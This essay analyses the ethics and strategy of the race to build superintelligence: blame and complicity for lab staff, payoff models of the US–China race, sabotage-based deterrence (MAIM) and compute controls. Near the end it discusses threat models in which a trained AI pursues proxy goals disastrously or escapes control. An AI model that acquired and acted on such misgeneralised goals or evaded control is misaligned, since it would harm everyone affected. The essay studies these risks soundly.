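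The most bitter exchange was about Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps. His name came up in a discussion of whether a man could be evil in his work and decent at home. One participant then quoted a description of what the philosopher Hannah Arendt called the banality of evil, "careerism without moral evaluation of the consequences of one's work", and said it fitted many people at frontier labs.

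Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI and lost much of his extended family in the Holocaust, found it abhorrent to be compared with a man who directed the killing of millions of real people, when any deaths from AI were hypothetical. He said he worked on alignment because he took the risk seriously, and was happy to talk to people who disagreed with him but not to people who made Nazi comparisons. Others replied that if their beliefs about AI were even roughly correct, the labs' staff were taking part in the worst atrocity in history, and no politer description would be accurate.

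Barak's point about hypothetical deaths only partly succeeds. We can criticise people for risking a catastrophe before one happens. But we treat a drunk driver who gets home safely differently from one who kills a child, and very differently from a murderer. Eichmann meant his victims to die, and nobody in this debate thinks Barak wants to kill anyone.

The comparison also relies on Arendt's description of Eichmann, which historians no longer believe, as the participant who applied it to AI researchers had just explained. Historians now think he was a committed antisemite who did his job with enthusiasm and pretended to be a dull bureaucrat at his trial. If so, he isn't an example of where thoughtless careerism leads. Critics could object to careerism at AI companies without mentioning him.

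### Four questions about blame

Much of this quarrel comes from treating several judgements as one. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug and he dies. We can ask:

- Was it wrong to give him the drug?
- Who else had a part in it?
- Is the nurse to blame, given what she believed?
- Is she a bad person?

The nurse clearly shouldn't have given the patient the drug. But if the pharmacist mislabeled the bottle, she isn't to blame, and he may be. If the label was correct and she didn't read it, she is to blame for carelessness, but she may still be a kind person and usually a careful nurse.

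For AI, the first question is whether it is wrong to build superintelligence at the present level of risk. That depends on how large the danger is, what people stand to gain and whether they have agreed to the risk. A researcher's good intentions make little difference. Several participants in the discussion thought that lab staff were committing an atrocity but declined to call them evil. One thought it might be reasonable for the United Nations to imprison nearly everyone working at the big AI companies, but added that most people in prison aren't evil.

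Complicity, meaning a share in someone else's wrongdoing, depends on what a particular person contributes. Miller condemned people who lobby for the industry or defend it on social media along with those who build the models. This is too broad, because someone who defends OpenAI in an online argument does much less to bring about superintelligence than someone who trains its models. If Teller's remark about souls was right, people can't cancel a past contribution by protesting afterwards. That would apply even to Rotblat, who stopped contributing but had already spent most of 1944 at Los Alamos.

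Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether honest belief removes blame. The Anthropic employee argued that taking a job at a lab doesn't usually break a moral rule, because people who take these jobs don't believe the work will do serious harm. Another participant replied that if you help elect a politician who seems principled and he then causes thousands of deaths, you bear some responsibility, and that if your company turns out to be a scam, you should help its victims. The law can also make a company pay for harm done by its product even if it followed every safety procedure.

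These examples show that people can owe something for harm they didn't foresee, but not that they are to blame for it. A company may have to pay compensation because the law holds it liable whether or not it was careless. The campaigner who trusted a dishonest politician should perhaps help to get rid of him, but she need not feel guilty for being deceived. An honest mistake is a good excuse unless the person was careless in making it, as Midgley seems to have been. The Anthropic employee accepted this, and thought negligence or wilful ignorance might be the main moral failing of many people at AI labs.

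Ignorance can't excuse researchers such as Hubinger, who publicly agree that the danger is serious. If his alignment work makes a catastrophe less likely, he may deserve praise. If he has poor grounds for believing that it does, he can be criticized for how he formed that belief.

We know least about character, and working at a lab is weak evidence of it. The Anthropic employee thought most colleagues were either unremarkable people with a vague story about doing good or principled people trying hard to improve the world, and added that the world would be a lot safer if only evil people could end it. A participant on the critics' side made a related point with a Talmud story in which Rabbi Meir prayed for the death of some hooligans in his neighbourhood, and his wife Berurya told him to pray for an end to their sins instead.

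With the questions separated, we can see what each comparison is good for.

| Comparison | Question it helps with | Main difference from AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco worker | Complicity in a harmful industry | Nobody seriously disputes that tobacco kills |
| Midgley | Blame for ignoring evidence | Many researchers state the danger openly |
| Teller | Whether curiosity excuses dangerous work | He was building a weapon |
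| Eichmann | Bad character | He intended people to die |

### Does moral stigma change an industry?

Miller cited the movements against slavery, landmines, chemical weapons and animal experiments as evidence that stigma works. He also argued that laws against AI would fail without stigma, because police and soldiers won't use force against AI developers unless they believe the law is morally right.

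That last claim is too strong. Police officers enforce speed limits and tax laws against people they don't regard as wicked. The historical examples are better evidence, but in each one stigma arrived alongside other changes. Smoking became disreputable in many countries at about the same time as doctors proved that it caused cancer and governments taxed it and banned its advertising, so we can't easily tell how much the stigma contributed. And by Miller's own figure, tobacco still kills 8 million people a year after decades of stigma.

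His examples also mostly concern practices, products and companies, whereas he wanted to stigmatise individuals, including ordinary researchers. One of his opponents could think of no campaign against nuclear weapons, tobacco or fossil fuels that had seriously targeted the researchers, so the tactic is largely untested. The same opponent noted that Lady Constance Lytton, a campaigner for women's suffrage, described the policemen and prison guards she met as good people and blamed their leaders. On this view, campaigners should criticise the heads of the labs and leave the staff alone.

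Many physicists shunned Teller, mainly because he had testified against Oppenheimer in 1954, when Oppenheimer lost his security clearance. America had already tested a hydrogen bomb by then, so the episode doesn't show whether shunning Teller sooner would have slowed his work.

Barak's reaction is a small piece of evidence against the tactic. He said that the thread gave him no wish to talk to people who held such views, and he compared their approach to the animal-rights group PETA's, which he didn't think was effective. He also believed that radicals often delay the causes they support. A critic can answer that the tactic aims to make the job shameful to future recruits and the public, whatever current staff think. That could work, but insiders may be slower to speak out if they expect their new allies to despise them, and people who doubt that AI is dangerous are most likely to listen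 to those who build it. Miller did offer whistleblowers a way back, though only after they had suffered the worst shame and ostracism of their lives.

Franck and his colleagues gave some better evidence for stigma in 1945. They pointed out that America had not used its large stocks of poison gas, and that in recent polls the public opposed using gas even if it would speed up victory over Japan. They added that gas was no more inhumane than bombs and bullets, so the public's revulsion was partly irrational, but it seemed to hold. Fear of retaliation probably also discouraged the use of gas. But the stigma had not stopped anyone from manufacturing it. If the danger from superintelligence begins when somebody builds it, a stigma that only discouraged people from using it would come too late.

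## The nuclear race as a reason to build or to stop

Fear of a rival can lead a country to make weapons it would prefer nobody had. People who compare AI with the nuclear arms race usually start from this fear, but they reach opposite conclusions. Some argue that we must build superintelligence first because otherwise a rival will. Others argue that we should agree with the rival not to build it, because both sides would lose the race.

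Anthropic used both arguments in 2026. In January, Amodei said at Davos that selling American AI chips to China would be "a bit like selling nuclear weapons" to North Korea, as Harvey (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO*. Anthropic also argued in a paper that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. But on 4 June, in a report on AI systems that improve themselves, the company urged its rivals to help build a multilateral regime of AI arms control, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The two positions are compatible because a country can negotiate from a lead, though it will find it hard to offer the other side anything if it always protects that lead.

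Most others have picked one side. Current Affairs, a magazine hostile to the race, notes that the White House has embraced an "AI Manhattan Project". ControlAI's campaign page *Superintelligent AI* argues for prohibiting superintelligence by citing experts who put the danger "on par with nuclear war". In September, world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) welcomed the call and asked for practical solutions. The historian Niall Ferguson sees little sign of an arms control agreement between the United States and China, and describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers (Ferguson, 2026).

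### Two games from one set of assumptions

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, begins with a simple nuclear race between two countries. Building the bomb lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that has the bomb alone can take 2 from the other. Each country does better to build whatever its rival does. If the rival abstains, building gains it 1 instead of nothing, and if the rival builds, building too means losing 1 instead of 2. So both build and both lose 1, when they would have lost nothing by both abstaining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

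The essay then replaces the bomb with a superintelligence that might kill everyone. If neither side builds it, each gets 0. If the side that finishes first keeps control, it gets *W* and the other side gets *L*. If it loses control, both get *D*. When both sides build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Let *q* be the chance that the winner's system kills everyone. A side that builds alone can then expect

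(1 − *q*)*W* + *qD*.

Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing −10 and extinction −90. If *q* is 5%, the payoffs are as follows, with ours first in each cell.

| *q* = 5% | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We abstain | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| We build | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and each gets −4.5. If *q* is 20%, the payoffs change.

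| *q* = 20% | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We abstain | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| We build | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Now we should build only if the rival does. If the rival abstains, the prize for building isn't worth a one-in-five risk of killing ourselves. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, both sides abstaining and both sides building, because in either case neither side gains by changing course alone.

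The only difference between the tables is the chance that the winner survives its victory. The game changes when building alone is worth exactly nothing, which happens at

*q* = *W* / (*W* + |*D*|).

With the numbers above, that is 10%. It would be 50% if extinction were only as bad as winning is good, and 1% if extinction were 99 times as bad. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, and thinks extinction is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, should therefore see the AI race as an assurance game. People who argue about whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma are often disagreeing about *q* without saying so.

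They may also disagree about *W*. In the comments on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, one reader pointed out that a superintelligence might let a leader live almost forever. Such a leader might accept a risk that most citizens would refuse. The author replied that government leaders aren't yet thinking about life extension, although the heads of labs may be. The reader expected government leaders to start thinking about it at about the same time as they start taking extinction seriously, which seems plausible.

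Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, get a similar result from a different choice. They assume that one of two countries will certainly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Each country decides only whether to proceed at a normal pace or to speed up by neglecting safety. The first to finish gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either has sped up, both also pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival speeds up wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

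(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and otherwise a game in which mutual caution is stable. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 20%, the left side is 24. Both countries will rush if the danger costs them 10, but they can both hold back if it costs them 40. This kind of restraint should be easier to negotiate than a ban, since neither country has to give up AGI.

### The racers' own premises

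Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that people who want America to race should already believe America is in an assurance game. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman draw three consequences from these assumptions.

First, a rival that sees an AI system able to defeat a superpower's army coming has a reason to attack before the system is ready. The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but then it would have no need to race. It could also keep the project secret, which is hard with huge data centres, or let China stay close enough to hope for victory, which would leave no time for safety. Second, such a system would be a catastrophe if nobody controlled it. It would probably have to improve very fast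 to outrun every competitor, which would give engineers little time to work out how to control it. Third, whoever controlled the system at home could overpower the courts and Congress, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to defend.

This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts the assumption about military advantage. It has less force against someone who expects AI to bring a gradual economic lead, although that person also has less to fear from coming second. (Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with a table in which a state that holds back while its rival races gets 2, and the racing state gets 0. That would make holding back the best policy in every case. The two numbers have evidently changed places.)

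### Why an assurance game can still end in a race

Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons because with AGI, unlike with a bomb, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action". A country that held back could not retaliate once its rival's AI was running, so Ash thinks holding back makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

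The formula gives 50% as the right threshold only if extinction is no worse than victory is good. It leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, which is what worries Ash, but that does affect how far we must trust the rival before we can safely abstain. In the table for 20%, we should abstain if we are more than 44% sure that the rival will too. If losing to the rival would be as bad as extinction, that figure rises to 80%. Two countries that hate each other can therefore both prefer a world without superintelligence and still race to build it.

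Inspections can assure each side that its rival has stopped. In an assurance game, such as a stag hunt, that is enough reason for a side to stop too. In a prisoner's dilemma it is not, so a treaty also needs penalties. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which applies the same ideas to companies, points out that anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt.

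Dodge and Hochberg don't expect an AI arms control agreement to hold. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026), they argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say courts would make American firms obey, while the Communist Party would make sure that its own members did not. They cite Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements and German conduct under the Treaty of Versailles.

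The difference in legal systems is a serious problem for any agreement that relies on promises. For ordinary military AI, such as drones, Dodge and Hochberg may well be right that each side would gain by cheating. But a government would cheat on a ban on superintelligence only if it expected to survive building it. If China's leaders put the risk at 20%, their secret project would endanger them as much as anyone. Few outsiders can know what they believe about the risk, which is a good reason to insist on inspections.

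Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a gloomier conclusion. In the model, each side chooses between deploying first and letting the other do so. A catastrophe would harm both sides equally in either case, so it cancels out of the comparison and leaves only the prize for being first. Under some conditions, both sides deploy even though each can expect to lose by it. Tan calls these conditions a "suicide region" and finds that the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* places Washington and Beijing in this region today.

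Tan is right to cancel out the danger if somebody is going to deploy anyway. In the table for 20%, too, a side that is certain its rival will build should build. But the danger does not cancel out when we compare a race with neither side building. Tan therefore explains well why a race is hard to stop once both sides expect one, but argues less convincingly that they can't avoid starting it. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't deter anyone while the winner still takes everything, which should worry people who expect a frightening accident to make governments more cautious.

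Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, map out when each outcome occurs. In their model a state either races, accepting a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses, which removes that risk from its own work but makes it slower. They measure the cost of a catastrophe in multiples of the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt that the technology is possible, their formulas give these results:

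- If the cost is below about 1.6, both race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

When one state is well ahead, it could pause while the other state races to overtake it. A proposal for a pause therefore has to give the state that is behind a reason to accept it.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control, which would make a moratorium more likely. The polls and expert statements they cite support this better than their evidence about policy does. One of their examples is President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. (Two of the authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.)

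People who think the danger is small may not see a dilemma. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two careless players earn 2 apiece each round, while two careful players earn only 1. Being careful leaves both better off overall only if carelessness carries more than about a 13% risk of losing everything. Below that, the players would rather both race than both hold back, so they have nothing to negotiate about. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases and almost certainly do no great harm is in this position, and neither payoff table gives them a reason to want a treaty.

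### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

The payoff tables show what each side would want to do. People at frontier labs often make a moral claim as well, that joining the race makes the world safer. The argument goes like this:

1. If we don't build superintelligence, someone else probably will.
2. They would handle it worse than we would.
3. If we join the race, we have a good chance of winning, and our victory would prevent theirs.
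4. Joining won't make the race much more dangerous.
5. Nothing else we could do would reduce the danger more.
6. We may build something dangerous if this reduces the total danger.
7. So we may build it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much each premise contributes. Suppose that if we abstain, there is a 90% chance that a rival builds superintelligence, and that the rival's system would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone. If we enter, each side has a 50% chance of building it first. Our system would carry a 15% risk, and the rival's would still carry 20%. In the last row of the table, our entry also speeds up the race, which adds 3 percentage points to the risk from each system.

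| | If the rival wins | If we win | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| We abstain | 90% × 20% | – | 18% |
| We enter | 50% × 20% | 50% × 15% | 17.5% |
| We enter and hasten the race | 50% × 23% | 50% × 18% | 20.5% |

Our system is a quarter less dangerous than the rival's, but entering the race reduces the total risk by only half a point, because we win only half the time and our entry makes it certain that somebody will build superintelligence. If our entry also raises each side's risk by more than half a point, it does more harm than good.

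The other premises have just as little room for error. Abstaining is safer if the chance that the rival builds is below 87.5%. It is also safer if staying out of the race lets us arrange an agreement with even a 3% chance of stopping the rival. The argument also depends on our victory ending the race. If the rival still builds after we have safely built our system, the total risk rises to 26%. To prevent that, we would have to use our superintelligence to stop everybody else, which would give them a reason to attack us.

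A lab that is much safer than its rivals, or much more likely to win, would have a better case for entering. If we had an 80% chance of winning, the total risk would be 16%, and entry would be worthwhile as long as it added less than 2 percentage points. But every lab can believe this about itself. If five companies each join because the other four are reckless, some of them are probably wrong about themselves, and together they have created the race that each uses to justify joining.

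So far, "worse" has meant "more likely to kill everyone". In arguments about China, it often means that China would use a working superintelligence to rule the world. *On extinction risk over time and AI* considers whether a permanent tyranny like the one in Orwell's *1984* might be worse than extinction, and allows that avoiding it could justify taking the risk. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. Because this government considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will build.

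Fear of the rival's rule makes the argument for entering the race much stronger. Suppose we score each option by adding its risk of extinction to the chance that the rival wins safely, weighted by how bad that victory would be compared with extinction. Even if our entry hastens the race, we should enter once we think the rival's safe victory is about 7.5% as bad as extinction, the point at which both options score about 23.4. Many Americans would rate Chinese domination of the world as worse than that. Few would say the same about Google winning instead of Anthropic, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to a race between companies.

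Not everyone would weigh tyranny like this. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. He said it was better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. A tyranny can fall, though one with a superintelligence might not. And if Chinese officials make the same calculation about their rival, they will also conclude that they should enter the race, and this reasoning will lead both governments into the prisoner's dilemma.

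The sixth premise could be disputed even if the numbers were favourable. When we enter, 7.5 of the 17.5 points of risk come from our own system. Like the worker at the pump, a company under a strict duty not to harm can't excuse itself by saying that a competitor would have done slightly more damage. A government may have more right than a company to take such a risk, because its citizens can vote it out, though foreigners can't.

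### What 43 studies take from the nuclear case

To learn what scholars gain from comparing AI with nuclear technology, Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works on AI governance that explicitly draw on the nuclear domain, then checked their reference lists for more. The 43 studies that met the criteria fall into four areas.

- Some study how scientists and governments dealt with nuclear technology in its first years. This group includes the work on Szilard's secrecy.
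- Others use Cold War ideas about deterrence and arms races to think about international security.
- Many look for models of international institutions and treaties.
- A newer group turns to nuclear power stations for lessons about safety regulation at home. One proposal would make AI developers demonstrate that certain risks stay below fixed limits, as nuclear operators do, and another borrows from the laws on who pays for a nuclear accident.

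Scholars in all four areas stress the differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI has uses throughout the economy, so most of them think the overall competition isn't an arms race, although the competition in military AI might be. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from the start. Inspectors can find a reactor more easily than they can check what a piece of software does. Countries also don't agree on the danger, because no AI event has yet frightened them as Hiroshima did.

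Hatz mainly argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences, because it supplies concepts for analysing dangerous rivalries, warnings about what won't work, and examples of radical proposals that serious people once considered. On this view, even learning that a remedy for the nuclear race would fail for AI is valuable.

Part of this is convincing, because concepts from the nuclear race can apply to AI even if a chip doesn't resemble a bomb. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, whose study Hatz reviews, combined the security dilemma of a nuclear race with the economics of competing for a patent. They found that spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging people to deploy less mature systems sooner.

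The warnings do depend on a similarity, however. We can learn about AI from the failure of a nuclear treaty only if whatever made the treaty fail is also present in the AI case. Hatz concedes that some minimal commonality helps, but the argument requires this shared cause. The technologies can differ in most other respects, as ginger beer and lifts do in law. And if we already know that a remedy won't work for software because nobody can verify software, the nuclear case adds little.

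Radical precedents can also encourage people to race. The Manhattan Project was as bold as any plan for international control, and a commission advising the US Congress cited it in 2024 when recommending a similar programme to acquire AGI. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* argues that comparing AI with nuclear war may revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It suggests nuclear winter as a better comparison, because the damage spreads through global systems in complicated and uncertain ways.

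Hatz's review can't show how useful the comparison is, because it covers only works that engage with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations from it. It would miss scholars who looked at nuclear history and found nothing to recommend. A better test is to see what happens when people apply a particular nuclear idea to AI.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the most prominent idea of this kind, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). It is adapted from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They could start with espionage and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb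 data centres. The paper argues that fear of this should deter every state from trying.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What a state must not do | Launch a nuclear attack | Try to build a superintelligence for its own dominance |
| How the rival responds | Retaliates after the attack | Sabotages the project before it succeeds |
| What the rival needs | Weapons that survive the attack | Early warning and a way to disable the project |

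This takes account of Ash's objection. Nobody can retaliate once a superintelligence is running, so the threat has to take effect earlier. But that requires the rival to know what is happening inside someone else's laboratories. Everyone notices a nuclear attack, whereas a state might learn of an AI breakthrough too late or imagine one that hasn't happened.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that nations would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the deterrence plan assumes. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists this problem among the first limits of the nuclear analogy. Suppose a state gains 10 if a secret project succeeds and loses 5 if a rival discovers and wrecks it. The project is then worth attempting if the chance of discovery is below two in three. A nervous rival might also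 mistake a data centre training a better chatbot for such a project and bomb it.

Even a state that knows about a project may have no mild way to stop it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage steadily harder. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, a state could only threaten missile strikes, and a crisis could turn into a war.

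*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for sabotage. The Allies attacked Germany's nuclear programme during the Second World War, the United States and Israel used cyberattacks against Iran's, and the United States did the same to North Korea's. These cases show that states are willing to sabotage a rival's nuclear programme. But all three campaigns were one-sided, whereas MAIM requires two great powers to hold each other back. One of the targets, North Korea, also acquired nuclear weapons.

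Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that the attempt to build superintelligence causes the tension, and that their plan would at least manage it through stabilising measures. This is a fair answer to critics who say MAIM creates the danger of war, but it doesn't show that the threats would work. A state that expects sabotage might hide its data centres and build faster.

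Events in 2026 made the last resort look more likely. On 1 March Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and set off fires. Kutuzov recalls that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had considered such strikes unlikely. Iran was not trying to prevent a superintelligence, so the attack is weak evidence about deterrence. But it shows that data centres are easy to damage and that at least one government is willing to attack them.

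MAIM supports Hatz on one point, because Hendrycks and colleagues started from MAD and their critics could then identify exactly which part of MAD was missing from MAIM. That doesn't justify using MAD's prestige to reassure people, since MAD relied on a certainty about retaliation that MAIM can't offer.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want the United States to become resilient enough to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than rely entirely on winning the race or stopping it. This would also make an agreement easier, since a country that can survive coming second needs less trust before it holds back. But resilience against a rival's army of drones would not protect a country from an AI system that nobody controls.

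### The Baruch Plan and an IAEA for AI

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international body would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear weapons and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study that Hatz reviews, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Growing hostility, secrecy and fears about sovereignty also hurt it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did better. The researchers think this was because each superpower could by then destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

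The cause of the Soviet refusal could easily recur with AI. If America asked China to stop while keeping its own lead in chips and models, Chinese leaders would see a rival that could start again at any time and win, rather than the mutual restraint in the top left cell of the payoff table. This is a problem for anyone who wants both an American lead and an arms control agreement, as Anthropic seems to. America might have to offer China something it could not otherwise get, such as information about America's largest data centres.

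The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Hassabis and Altman have both cited it as a model for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the system around the agency as essentially an export cartel, in which a group of countries shares nuclear materials with those that promise not to build weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. The article also argues that even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually, so there is no clear threshold for an agency to enforce, though it acknowledges that superintelligence might create one.

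### Chips and uranium

If an agency for AI controls anything physical, it will probably be the specialised chips that companies use to train their models. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count the need for physical inputs as the one fortunate similarity between AI and nuclear weapons, since a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium and a frontier model needs thousands of advanced chips. They think most of the differences between the two make AI harder to control.

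| | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Few states can produce bomb-grade material | One firm in Taiwan dominates production of the best chips and depends on machines from one Dutch firm |
| Detection | Radiation helps inspectors | Chips emit none, and smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers into China |
| Peaceful use | Power stations can run without bomb-grade fuel | The same chips and models can serve good or bad purposes |
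| Copies | Every new bomb needs more material | Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them |
| Substitutes | None for a first fission bomb | Better algorithms can do the same work with fewer chips |

The last two rows count most heavily against a regime that tries to keep AI from spreading. Once a company has published a model, an agency can't recall it by counting chips. But a treaty against superintelligence would aim only to prevent anyone from training the first one. If that takes an enormous data centre, inspectors could look for the building and its power supply, and it would matter much less that people can copy older models. Katzke and Futerman think such a project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That may be too hopeful, because companies already build enormous data centres for ordinary customers, so inspectors would have to find out what was running inside.

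Better algorithms are a harder problem because they steadily shrink the data centre a violator needs. A limit on chips would therefore have to become stricter every year, and it would delay the danger without ending it. AI Frontiers makes a similar point about export controls, which give a country time before its competitors catch up but leave it to decide how to use that time.

Smaller nuclear-age measures may be easier to apply to AI. Klyman and Piliero recall that the United States gave the Soviet Union the design of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon. Each side was safer if the other's weapons had them too. An American lab that found a reliable way to control its models would have the same reason to share it with Chinese labs, unless it also helped them build something more dangerous. Klyman and Piliero also suggest copying the 1972 agreement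 under which American and Soviet ships gave each other notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Governments could announce large training runs in the same way, and rivals would then have less reason to assume the worst.

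## What analogies can show about a technology without precedent

Governments have a reason to count chips and inspect data centres only if superintelligence would be dangerous, and nothing in the history of the Cold War can tell us whether it would. The other comparisons have the same gap. We can agree that a taxi driver mustn't jump the bridge and still not know whether training the next model is anything like jumping a bridge. Every moral analogy about AI therefore borrows a factual premise about how dangerous AI is, and people often supply that premise with another analogy. For example:

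1. Anyone who brings a dangerous animal into a crowded house without asking wrongs the people inside.
2. A powerful AI is like a chimpanzee raised at home, which may be charming when young and maul someone as an adult.
3. The labs are bringing powerful AI into everyone's house without asking.
4. So the labs wrong everyone.

Few people will dispute the moral principle in step 1. The argument depends on step 2, which is a prediction about a machine based on the behaviour of an ape.

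Other comparisons serve the same purpose. Stuart Russell has said that building superhuman AI is a bit like inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith prefers the comparison to an engineered virus, because an escaped virus becomes harder and harder to contain. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, uses human evolution as his analogy.

### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

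In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people who worry about AI should largely stop using such analogies. He accepts that they can explain an idea or show that something is possible, but he objects that people then treat them as evidence that it is likely. A vivid analogy also leaves the audience with a detailed picture of how future AI will behave, even if the speaker never claimed to have one.

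The chimpanzee came from a podcast interview with Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress. She argued that a baby chimpanzee or a lion cub raised with great care may still attack you when it grows up. Barnett asked why she chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid. He suspected that people pick whichever animal suits their conclusion.

The chimpanzee is a good answer to someone who thinks an AI must be safe because it has behaved well so far. Like Thomson's violinist, it is a counterexample to a general principle. But the argument about the crowded house has to show more than that a death is possible, since almost anything might kill somebody, including a retriever, and we still let people bring retrievers home.

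Cotra's defenders could say that a chimpanzee resembles a superintelligence more closely than a retriever does because it can overpower its owner. That matters if the animal turns on its owner, but it doesn't show whether it will. There is some reason to prefer the retriever on that question, since people bred dogs for generations to be good company, and the labs likewise train and select their models to be helpful. But people disagree about whether such training will give a superintelligence reliably good aims, and choosing either animal as the analogy assumes an answer.

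Barnett also noticed a double standard. People who fear AI are quick to find fault with soothing comparisons, such as the one with Google Maps. Cotra objected to it because programmers wrote the code that determines what Google Maps does, whereas an AI system gets its behaviour from training. She was right, but an equally strict critic would point out that nobody trains a chimpanzee on a library of human writing. The alien comparison has this weakness too. Aliens would arrive from elsewhere knowing nothing of our culture, while AI models learn from what people have written, and their developers can inspect and alter every number inside them. (Being able to inspect the numbers is not the same as understanding them, so an AI could still surprise us as an alien might.)

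### Human evolution as a training run

The comparison with evolution is more serious, because it describes a mechanism. It goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left the most copies of their genes.
2. It didn't make people want to spread their genes. It gave them a taste for sugar and sex, which used to have that effect.
3. In the modern world these desires no longer serve the genes so well. People eat sweets until they are ill, and they use contraception.
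4. Training an AI is similar, because it keeps whatever changes make the system score better.
5. So an AI may end up wanting things that merely went together with a high score in training, and pursue them disastrously when its circumstances change.

Soares expects the change to come suddenly. He thinks an AI's abilities will at some point extend far beyond what it was trained on, but its good behaviour will turn out to be shallow and will not extend with them.

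Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, objects to how this argument compares modern people with their ancestors. The worry about AI is that developers train a system in one environment and then put *the same system* into another. But each modern person has learned from birth in the modern world, guided by pleasure and pain, rather than growing up in the prehistoric world and then moving to ours. In Pope's terms, we and our ancestors are different training runs. If engineers trained one system in environment A and a fresh copy in environment B, nobody would be surprised to see the two behave differently.

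A man who eats too much ice cream is doing what his training encouraged, because his brain has rewarded him for eating it since he was three. He would be a better parallel for the AI worry if he had grown up eating only fruit and then, on meeting something new as an adult, had started to behave in a way that nothing in his upbringing had rewarded.

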